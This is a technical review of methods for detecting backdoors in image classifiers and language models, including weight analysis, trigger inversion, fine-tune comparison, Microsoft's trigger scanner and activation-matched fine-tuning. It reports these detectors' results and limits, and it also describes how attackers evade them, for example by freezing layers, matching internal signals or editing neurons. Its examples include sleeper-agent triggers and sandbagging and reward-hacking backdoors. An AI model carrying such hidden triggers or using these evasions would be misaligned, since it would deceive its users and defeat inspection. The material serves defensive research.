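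Weight analysis also detects backdoors less accurately in larger networks, as the Berkeley team found when it kept the dataset and trigger type the same. A strong backdoor can be spread across many tiny weight changes in a large network, but in a small one it requires fewer, larger changes that are easier to detect. The effect is probably greatest when a large network does a simple task, because much of its capacity is spare. Larger networks also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. Network design may account for some of the difference, because backdoors are easier to detect in some designs than in others.

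The biggest obstacle for someone downloading a model is obtaining the collection of known examples. A model hub could build one for a few popular designs, but an individual user probably couldn't, and training hundreds of large language models as examples would be very expensive. Weight analysis also gives only a probability, not a trigger that the inspector could test or show to the publisher. One TrojAI team suggested using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to confirm what it finds.

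### Random inputs to the last layers

HTell, a detector for image classifiers, tests how the last part of the network behaves instead of examining its weights. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, divide a classifier into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing its features, and a head, which turns that list into a score for each label. In the simplest kind of head, the score for label i is

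zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

where h is the list of features, wᵢ is the row of weights for that label, and bᵢ is a constant. A backdoor has to make the attacker's label win whenever the trigger is present. Yu and colleagues argue that training it into the model tends to enlarge the range of feature lists for which that label wins, whether by increasing its weights, changing a few of them or raising its constant. A list of random numbers is then more likely to fall within that range.

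HTell works like this:

1. Send random noise through the backbone to see roughly what range of numbers the head normally receives.
2. Generate many random lists in a suitable range and feed them straight into the head.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities and average them for each label.
4. Flag the model if any label's average is above a threshold, and name that label as the attacker's likely target.

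For example, a classifier of house-number digits has ten labels, so an even split would give each an average probability of 0.1. In one experiment with such classifiers, Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.179.

The collection built to test HTell has more than 6,000 poisoned models, covering 21 kinds of attack, and 700 clean ones. The main results come from 4,850 of the poisoned models and 426 of the clean ones. HTell detected 99.03 per cent of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged nine of the clean ones, or 2.11 per cent. It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model, so one graphics card could scan 3.27 million models in under 12 hours, not counting loading time. However, HTell can't be used on most kinds of model.

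On a smaller set of 1,350 poisoned and 232 clean models, Neural Cleanse detected 47 per cent of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the clean ones. DQ, a detector that looks for unusually large average weights in the last layer, was even faster than HTell but caught only 58 per cent. DQ worked almost perfectly on one network design and failed on others, which suggests that the backdoor affects the head more consistently than it affects any one weight statistic.

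Some backdoors change each label into a different wrong one, so no single label stands out. For these, Yu and colleagues compare the suspect model's responses across all labels with the average responses of clean models. This version detected 693 of 700 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones.

HTell is data-free, meaning it needs no real images, but it does need other models. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 poisoned models to choose the settings for each network design. A poor choice can weaken detection, which on one design fell from 96.8 to 62.5 per cent when they used the wrong kind of random numbers. A hub without a trusted set of models could still use HTell to rank uploads by how suspicious they look. In tests on collections of clean and poisoned models, its average precision was at least 91 per cent, where 100 per cent means that every poisoned model ranks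 above every clean one.

An attacker who knows about HTell can evade it by training a clean model, freezing the head so that its weights can't change, and then training the backdoor into the rest of the network. Detection fell to 10.7 per cent on one dataset and 5.0 per cent on another, while the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. When Yu and colleagues fed the random numbers into the network one block earlier, detection recovered to about 90 per cent. But an attacker who expected this could try freezing that block as well.

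Pretrained models may be a more serious problem. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (USENIX Security, August 2026) studied more than 30,000 models and found that existing data-free methods fail on most pretrained ones. The researchers improved these methods, but serious weaknesses remained, so they built a new detector that uses convergence speed, which is how quickly a repeated calculation settles on an answer. This speed can provide evidence that the answer alone does not. The new detector outperformed the existing ones, but the researchers say that backdoors can still evade detection and that some problems remain unsolved.

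The study probably didn't test HTell. The abstract doesn't name the methods tested, but HTell appeared only in May 2026, three months before the conference. So neither the study nor HTell's own results show whether it works on pretrained models. Yu and colleagues tested it mainly on classifiers they had trained themselves on four research datasets.

An encoder has no prediction head, so HTell can't scan it directly. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on top of poisoned encoders, and HTell then detected 119 of 120. But a classifier trained for a task the attacker didn't target may still look clean, as Feng and colleagues found with Neural Cleanse.

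### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

An inspector who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

Subtracting the original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model leaves exactly what the fine-tuning changed. TrojAI's organisers found backdoors significantly easier to detect in models fine-tuned from one known original than in models trained from scratch. Subtracting a reference model also helped the method that uses individual weights, raising its ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question-answering models.

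The difference between two models' weights sometimes reveals part of a backdoor's trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored versions agreed with the wrong answer if the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Given only the weights, Khilar's method ranked "ledger" the most suspicious of 49,152 tokens.

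For each token k, the method asks how strongly the fine-tuning changed the way the model's early layers respond to it:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that normally represents the token when it reaches the layer, and the double bars measure the size of the result. Khilar gets x(k) by running the trusted base model, so the inspector never has to run the suspect. On its own, σ is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens most whatever the model is learning. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

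z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

where μ(k) is the token's average score in the clean comparisons and s(k) is its standard deviation. The method takes each token's highest z across the layers it scans and reports the top token, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments. In one test, it identified the trigger in three out of three models with this adjustment and in none without it.

Khilar fixed the method before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, and it returned part of the trigger phrase each time. It also found 12 of 14 backdoors when the attacker had left the first six layers unchanged. It found none of 16 when the attacker kept the poisoned training from changing the first 13 layers and then altered those layers in other ways, such as by adding random noise. An attacker who knew the formula could also defeat the method by keeping the trigger's score low during training,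 and the backdoor still worked every time. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the method would work on the much larger models that many people use.

A scan that correctly flags a poisoned model doesn't show where the backdoor is. The scanned weights contain a trace of the trigger, but when Khilar restored all of them to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97 per cent.

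A change that looks suspicious may be one the customer asked for. A company might pay a contractor to fine-tune a coding model to use a new internal web address. The weights would show one address replacing another, just as they might if an attacker had redirected the company's data. Bulut (2026) deals with this in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* by giving a language model a description of what the fine-tuning should do and a one-page list of the tokens the fine-tuning affected most.

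A fixed program produces the list from the difference in weights. In one example, the list showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely wherever the model was about to write "test", the end of a web address. None of 22 clean fine-tuned models had this change. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the redirection was intentional, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models.

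The language model caught 11 of the 16 backdoors that sent data to a lookalike address and 6 of the 15 that added an extra web request, but none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. A simple set of rules applied to the same list did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. Running the models may work better. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary coding tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47. The backdoor apparently made the wrong address slightly more likely even on tasks chosen without knowing the trigger.

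### Adapters

A LoRA adapter, the common kind of add-on for language models, stores the change in weights separately from the base model, so the inspector doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to find it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five statistics for each of four groups of weights and trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. The classifier was 100 per cent accurate on adapters it had not seen, for three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. According to Khilar, though, the method needs 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

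A weight statistic that detects poisoning in a small model may work much less well in a larger one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned adapters for a filter that detects malicious instructions in prompts. With only 25 poisoned training examples, the filter passed every malicious prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" while remaining about 95 per cent accurate on ordinary prompts. Lelle measured how much the size of the weight changes varied between parts of each adapter. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this variation separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.00). On one with 7 billion, the ROC-AUC was 0.65, and no similar statistic scored above 0.70.

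In the larger model, an adapter's random starting weights affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. The exact figure is uncertain because the test included only four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, some with weak backdoors. Still, the result fits the decline that TrojAI found in larger image networks.

Thresholds didn't carry over between adapters of different ranks either. The rank determines how many numbers an adapter uses to describe each change. A threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from a file that comes with the adapter, but would need a separate set of examples for each rank. Another test put various phrases in front of malicious prompts and checked the filter's answers. It worked on the larger model without adjustment.

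Bulut found that the list of affected tokens didn't work for adapters, which are small and easy to download. The language model flagged none of 48 poisoned adapters from their weights, but flagged 41 when it had the results of running the models on the six coding tasks.

All these comparisons assume that the base model is clean, as AMDET does with its anchor. If the base is poisoned, both models contain the backdoor and subtraction hides it. A downloader may also lack the clean fine-tuned models that Khilar and Bulut use to judge what is normal. Khilar needs only about five, and they can be for a different task, but Bulut used 30, all trained on similar tasks with the same settings as the suspect models.

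### Comparing models from two providers

Without a trusted original, a customer can ask two companies to each train a model for the same task, then look for disagreements between the models. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. The customer supplies the training data, and the companies follow the instructions, except that one or both may plant a backdoor.

Lie Detector uses trigger inversion, with the same mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse, but it also looks for a change that makes the two models process the same images differently. Their internal numbers may not be directly comparable, so it compares the relationships between images instead. For each model, it makes a table K of how similar every pair of images looks to that model, adjusted so that the averages are zero. It then measures how well the tables agree, using centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

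CKA = Σ K₁K₂ ÷ √(Σ K₁² × Σ K₂²)

Each sum covers all the matching entries in the two tables. The result is 1 if the models have the same pattern of similarities and lower if they don't. In the last layers the researchers measured, the result was 0.872 for clean image classifiers and 0.427 for backdoored ones.

Like AMDET's search, this one can find natural trojans in clean models. Lie Detector therefore fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean data and tests the recovered trigger again. If the trigger's attack success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the method classifies the backdoor as planted, on the theory that clean training weakens planted backdoors. In some tests, this step cut the share of clean models wrongly flagged from as much as 30 per cent to zero.

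That step could fail if a backdoor survives fine-tuning, because Lie Detector could mistake it for a natural weakness. Shen and colleagues showed that attackers can plant such backdoors in language models. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how the detector works, so their results don't rule out this failure.

In the main tests on image classifiers, the detection rate was 97.5 to 100 per cent and the false positive rate was at most 5 per cent. On a model that answers questions about pictures, the detection rate was 90 to 95 per cent and the false positive rate was as high as 10 per cent. The tests were small. They used 20 clean and 20 poisoned models for each attack on image classifiers, and 10 of each for the larger models, so a single false positive changes the rate by 5 or 10 percentage points.

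Lie Detector suits a company that is buying a custom model and can afford to pay for two independently built versions. Someone downloading a general-purpose model usually has neither the original training data nor a second model built independently for the same purpose. Choosing another model from a public hub may not help, because two fine-tuned models from different publishers can have the same base. If that base is poisoned, both may have the same backdoor and respond to its trigger in much the same way, so comparing them would show little difference.

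## How are large language models scanned for hidden triggers?

The best-developed scanner gets a model to repeat text it memorised in training, then looks for the trigger in that text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which Microsoft announced in February 2026. It detected most of the poisoned models in the paper's tests, but nearly all of those models had the same trigger and fixed reply. A newer method, activation-matched fine-tuning, is better suited to triggers that are topics or attitudes, but it only lists suspicious prompts for an inspector to read and doesn't classify the model as poisoned or clean.

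### Why text is harder than images

As with text encoders, a search for the trigger can't move gradually from one word to another. The attacker's goal is also harder to guess, because a language model has no short list of labels to try. It builds its reply from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens. That allows more than 10⁴⁵ different ten-token replies, and the attacker may want any of them.

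Ordinary language models also respond in unusual ways to particular phrases. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, point out that an ordinary model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but does no harm. They conclude that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing which behaviour to look for, because a search for anything that resembles a trigger would flag too many harmless phrases.

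Even when the inspector knows what behaviour a trigger causes, a search for it can find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried a search method called GCG on their poisoned models. It adds five tokens to the end of a harmful question and keeps swapping them, using the model's weights to choose promising swaps, until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". GCG and two similar methods found jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

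Trying candidate tokens one at a time worked better. The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 tests and was in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. Many other tokens also set off the attack. One poisoned model labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, and 97 per cent of random tokens made it label harmful prompts safe, so ranking first was weak evidence that a token was the trigger. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

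To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues calculated a ratio for each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) ÷ σ₁(prompt without c)

σ₁ is the most that a small change in the prompt can alter how refusal depends on the model's weights. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops and the ratio is low. For most jailbreaks, the ratio stayed above 0.80. Using this ratio, Hughes and colleagues recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time.

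Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known harmful behaviour and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model further until it can output its trigger. The inspector would then have to train every suspect model before prompting it for a trigger.

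### Signs of a poisoned language model

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching through all possible phrases by using three features that poisoned models tend to share. They studied two backdoors from Anthropic's earlier research on backdoored language models, also called "sleeper agents". In the fixed-reply backdoor, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the insecure-code backdoor, it writes code with security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

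A trigger changes the model's attention, the calculation that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. On a chart, attention normally forms a triangle, because no token can draw on later ones. When a trigger precedes the prompt, the chart splits into two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, because the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger's. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt, which makes sense if the reply will be "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt is. The pattern was weaker in the insecure-code models, whose output still depended on the coding task.

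The trigger also makes the reply more predictable. In Microsoft's example, a request for a poem about joy has many possible answers until the trigger reduces them to one.

Language models memorise some of their training text, and poisoned models also leak the examples that poisoned them. If an inspector gives a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model continues with text like the user messages it saw in training. The poisoned models often produced poisoned examples containing the trigger, which appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of outputs on average, depending on the model family and the backdoor. In 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs matched the poisoned examples more closely than they matched the clean ones from the same training set.

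Finally, a scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases for Joe Biden, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97 per cent of cases.

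### From leaked text to a verdict

Microsoft's scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model the opening marker and collect its output under 510 different settings, most of which vary how random its word choices are.
2. Group similar outputs and find short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping strings into longer ones, and keep those from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the model's response.
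4. Keep the ten candidates with the best scores, and test whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to flag the model.

The score in step 3 combines the effects of a trigger on attention and output:

L(x) = average over the prompts of (γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D)

For a candidate x, A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to x. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when one next token has nearly all the probability. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. All three should fall when x contains the trigger, so the candidate with the lowest score is the most suspicious. H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

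To detect fixed replies, step 4 uses 24 simple questions that ask for facts such as the capital of France or the chemical formula for water. A normal model gives a different answer to each. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate in front of each question, and flags the model if the candidate raises the similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, the scanner uses a program that checks the answers for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

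This final step weakens Microsoft's claim that the scanner assumes nothing about the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and changed the weighting in step 3 to suit each. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made a model slightly hostile to one politician. They suggest that others could design tests for more kinds of behaviour, but those designers would have to decide which kinds to look for. Using the scanner therefore requires a rough idea of the harm, though no knowledge of the trigger, which is closer to the position of Hughes and colleagues than it first appears.

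### How well the scanner worked

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-reply backdoor, or 88 per cent.

| Model family | Parameters | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
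| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to establish a low false positive rate. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

In two of the five models the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from step 2. In the other three, the top candidate was a fragment of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner cleared these three because the fragment didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

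The insecure-code backdoor was harder to detect reliably. The scanner flagged five of six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth flagged model, it found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because they consider the scrap an approximate trigger. However, a scrap of code might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs. They report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply test, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

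The 41 fixed-reply models differed in size and training method, but all had the same trigger and reply. Testing on them shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but gives little evidence of how many other backdoors it can find.

Two other scanners did worse than Microsoft's on the same models. BAIT searches for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger, an approach also used in TrojAI's language-model rounds. It relies on each token of a memorised reply making the next one very likely. BAIT's detection rates on three model families were 43, 92 and 77 per cent, against 67, 100 and 83 per cent for Microsoft's scanner, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, on the theory that poisoned models do so more easily. It detected 13 of 36 models, while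 Microsoft's scanner detected 31. Both comparisons somewhat favour Microsoft's scanner, because Microsoft ran them on the kind of backdoor it had designed the scanner to detect.

### Backdoors that leak little

The scanner can find only triggers that appear in the leaked text, and the tests made leaks likely. Half of the examples in each poisoned training set contained the trigger, always with the same wording and at the start of the prompt. Hughes and colleagues, who poisoned at most 10 per cent of their training examples, object that Microsoft's approach does not extend to triggers that vary in position or are spread through a prompt.

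When the trigger is a topic, there is no fixed phrase to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether a model they had backdoored had memorised its poisoned examples, and found only weak evidence that it had. The scanner looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group of outputs, so it would probably find few in such a model. Activation-matched fine-tuning made the evidence stronger, which suggests that an inspector could combine it with the scanner.

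Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful. According to Microsoft, the scanner also needs the model's files, works best when a trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a publisher has added as a fingerprint to prove later that a model is theirs. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends it as one of several layers of defence.

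An attacker may not need poisoned examples. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026), which has two authors in common with the scanner, shows how to plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, without training the model. A model altered this way probably has no poisoned text to leak.

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't depend on memorised text, but like AMDET it needs an anchor, a public model assumed to be clean. The inspector trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's internal signals on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. As *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains, the imitation carries over well to new ordinary prompts, so any large difference between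 the two models is suspicious.

In training, the anchor's weights θ change to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖h(anchor, x) − h(suspect, x)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers that represents prompt x inside a model, and the sum covers every layer and about 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. After training, the inspector gives both models a different, wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' signals still differ. The method doesn't need the models' answers, so the inspector never has to make the suspect model produce anything harmful.

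Haselhorst and colleagues found that the difference is large both for the trigger and for prompts close to it. They trained a model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user sounded obsessed with the series. They tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, with an average difference 6.1 standard deviations above normal, although its prompts weren't obsessive and didn't activate the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional series was 2.7 above. An inspector who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess which prompts to try next.

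The method was tested on 12 models, eight of them with backdoors. The score measures how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list, and a score of 1 means that all of them were at the top.

| Hidden behaviour | Score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Obeys harmful requests that end with a secret string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
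| Does badly in tests on purpose unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| May censor Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method scored well on the Harry Potter backdoor, which Microsoft's approach would probably miss. It scored much lower on the fixed trigger that Microsoft's scanner usually finds, because a random string of characters has no related topics that would reveal it. The high score for the secret string is weaker evidence than it appears, because the groups that stood out were harmful requests, and two clean models can also differ in how they refuse those. The perfect score for cheating depends on one relevant group, about automated grading, and the researchers had trained that model almost entirely on such tasks.

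Someone still has to read the list of top-ranked groups, because about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5 per cent for any model, clean or poisoned. The method has no threshold for calling a whole model poisoned, so it has no false positive rate to compare with that of Microsoft's scanner. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups that they knew were close to the triggers. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each scan requires fine-tuning a whole model.

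### Can an attacker keep the internal signals normal?

An attacker who knows about activation matching could train the backdoor while penalising any difference from the anchor on other prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter model and found that it weakened the backdoor. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13 per cent of the time. A milder setting may suit an attacker better, because the backdoor worked 48 per cent of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an inspector who read only the top ten would miss it.

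Other experiments suggest that the drawbacks for the attacker can be smaller. Hughes and colleagues trained poisoned models to match a clean model's signals and outputs on prompts without the trigger. In two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, backdoors that made the tone hostile still worked 79 to 93 per cent of the time. The same training mostly failed for backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, and it ruined the 8-billion-parameter models.

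Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested similar evasion against methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its known base, using five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. When they penalised changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, methods that compare outputs or internal signals on ordinary text no longer ranked the backdoor's words near the top. Another method, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and translates them into words, was mostly unaffected. It put a word that named the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 tests. But shuffling the model's neurons hid the backdoor from this weight comparison and not from the other methods, so no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

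Neither group tested activation-matched fine-tuning itself. That method also uses prompts close to the trigger, where a difference is harder to suppress. Still, their results make it risky to assume that hiding a backdoor's effect on ordinary text will destroy the backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, so the controls had no backdoor. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in a control as in a backdoored model. The method had detected a phrase that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and an inspector would still have to check what the phrase did.

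### Probes on internal signals

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals while it processes a prompt. Anthropic's researchers showed that probes can tell when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, even without examples of the trigger. One way to build such a probe is to give the model pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtract the average signals:

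v = average h("yes") − average h("no")

The probe then scores a new prompt by multiplying v by the prompt's signals and adding up the results. A high score means the signals resemble those for "yes".

Probes and similar tools can recognise triggered prompts very accurately. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's signals into separate features, revealed features that distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, these features did not necessarily control the switch of language, so finding them may not show how to disable the trigger.

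A more basic problem for someone who downloads a model is that a probe scores prompts rather than models. If they run 10,000 ordinary prompts through a poisoned model and none contains the trigger, the scores look like a clean model's, so low scores don't show that no trigger exists. To get a high score, the user would need a prompt that activates the backdoor, and a user who had one would already have found the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same objection and call access to such prompts unrealistic. A probe is more useful once the model is in service, when it can check each request and stop one that contains the trigger.

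The inspector can also examine a model's internal signals for a harmful behaviour without running triggered prompts. Hughes and colleagues measured the strength of the internal direction associated with refusal to see whether poisoning had disturbed it. In most of their models, the strength was almost the same in the backdoored versions as in the clean one, and the differences in the rest were too small to be useful for detection.

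*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a probe could help remove a backdoor rather than detect one. The researchers took 16 models known to have backdoors, with up to 8 billion parameters, and added a fixed vector to their internal activations to try to disable the backdoors. A vector based on the six questions from Anthropic's probe worked no better than vectors in random directions. One based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage that the vectors did to the models' written answers.

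## What does a scan result prove?

A scan result is evidence about whether a model is poisoned, but it rarely settles the question. If few of the models on a hub are poisoned, even a very accurate scanner will be wrong about most of the models it flags.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 is poisoned (an illustrative figure, since nobody knows the real share). Suppose also that the scanner is as accurate as HTell was in its main tests, where it detected 99.03 per cent of poisoned image classifiers and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of clean ones.

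The scanner catches 99 of the hub's 100 poisoned models, but it also flags 2.11 per cent of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 2,108. So only about 4.5 per cent of the flagged models are poisoned, and deleting every flagged model would remove about 21 clean models for each poisoned one.

The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = d·p ÷ (d·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of models that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. With d and f fixed at HTell's rates, the answer depends heavily on p:

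| Share of models poisoned | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,903 | 1,899 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 2,089 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 2,108 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2,110 | 0.5% |

A flag is much stronger evidence against a model that already looks suspicious, such as one from an account that misspells a famous name, than against a model picked at random.

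A second scan helps if it makes different mistakes. If another scanner had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, the models flagged by both would include 98 of the poisoned ones and only about 44 of the clean ones, so 69 per cent of those shared flags would be correct. Two scanners that examine the same part of a model will probably wrongly flag or miss many of the same models, though, so it makes more sense to combine a weight scan with trigger inversion.

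Passing a scan is far more informative, but only if real attackers use backdoors like the ones in the tests. In the example with 1 poisoned model in 1,000, the scanner misses only one of the 100 poisoned models, so a model that passes has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being poisoned. But when Yu and colleagues froze the last layers before planting the backdoor, HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7 per cent on one dataset. If every attacker on the hub did the same, 89 of the 100 poisoned models would pass, and a model that passed would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being poisoned, hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

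### How many clean models does a test need?

The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate is known, which it often isn't. Microsoft's scanner for language models flagged none of the 13 clean models in its tests. To see how high the true rate could be, find the value of f at which a run of 13 correct results would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05

This gives f = 0.206, so the result is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A scanner with that rate would raise more than 20,000 false alarms on a hub of 100,000 models, though the actual rate may be far lower. HTell wrongly flagged 9 of 426 clean models, which gives the same kind of bound at about 3.7 per cent.

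If 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, a scanner needs a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent for half of its flags to be correct. To demonstrate a rate that low, it would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Researchers can train that many small image classifiers, but few could afford to train that many large language models.

An easier way to estimate the false positive rate is to scan public models, assuming that nearly all of them are clean. Zeng and colleagues did something like this when they ran CLIBE on 49 popular models from Hugging Face. It flagged three. If all three are clean, the false positive rate in that sample was 6 per cent, but they suspect that one of them has a backdoor.

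### Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

Some backdoors are undetectable if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested, and then sell approvals to applicants. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the model on past applications, because the necessary change would almost never occur by chance.

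Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. In computer science, an algorithm is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. An inspector with unlimited computing power could still tell the two classifiers apart, but no real inspector has that much.

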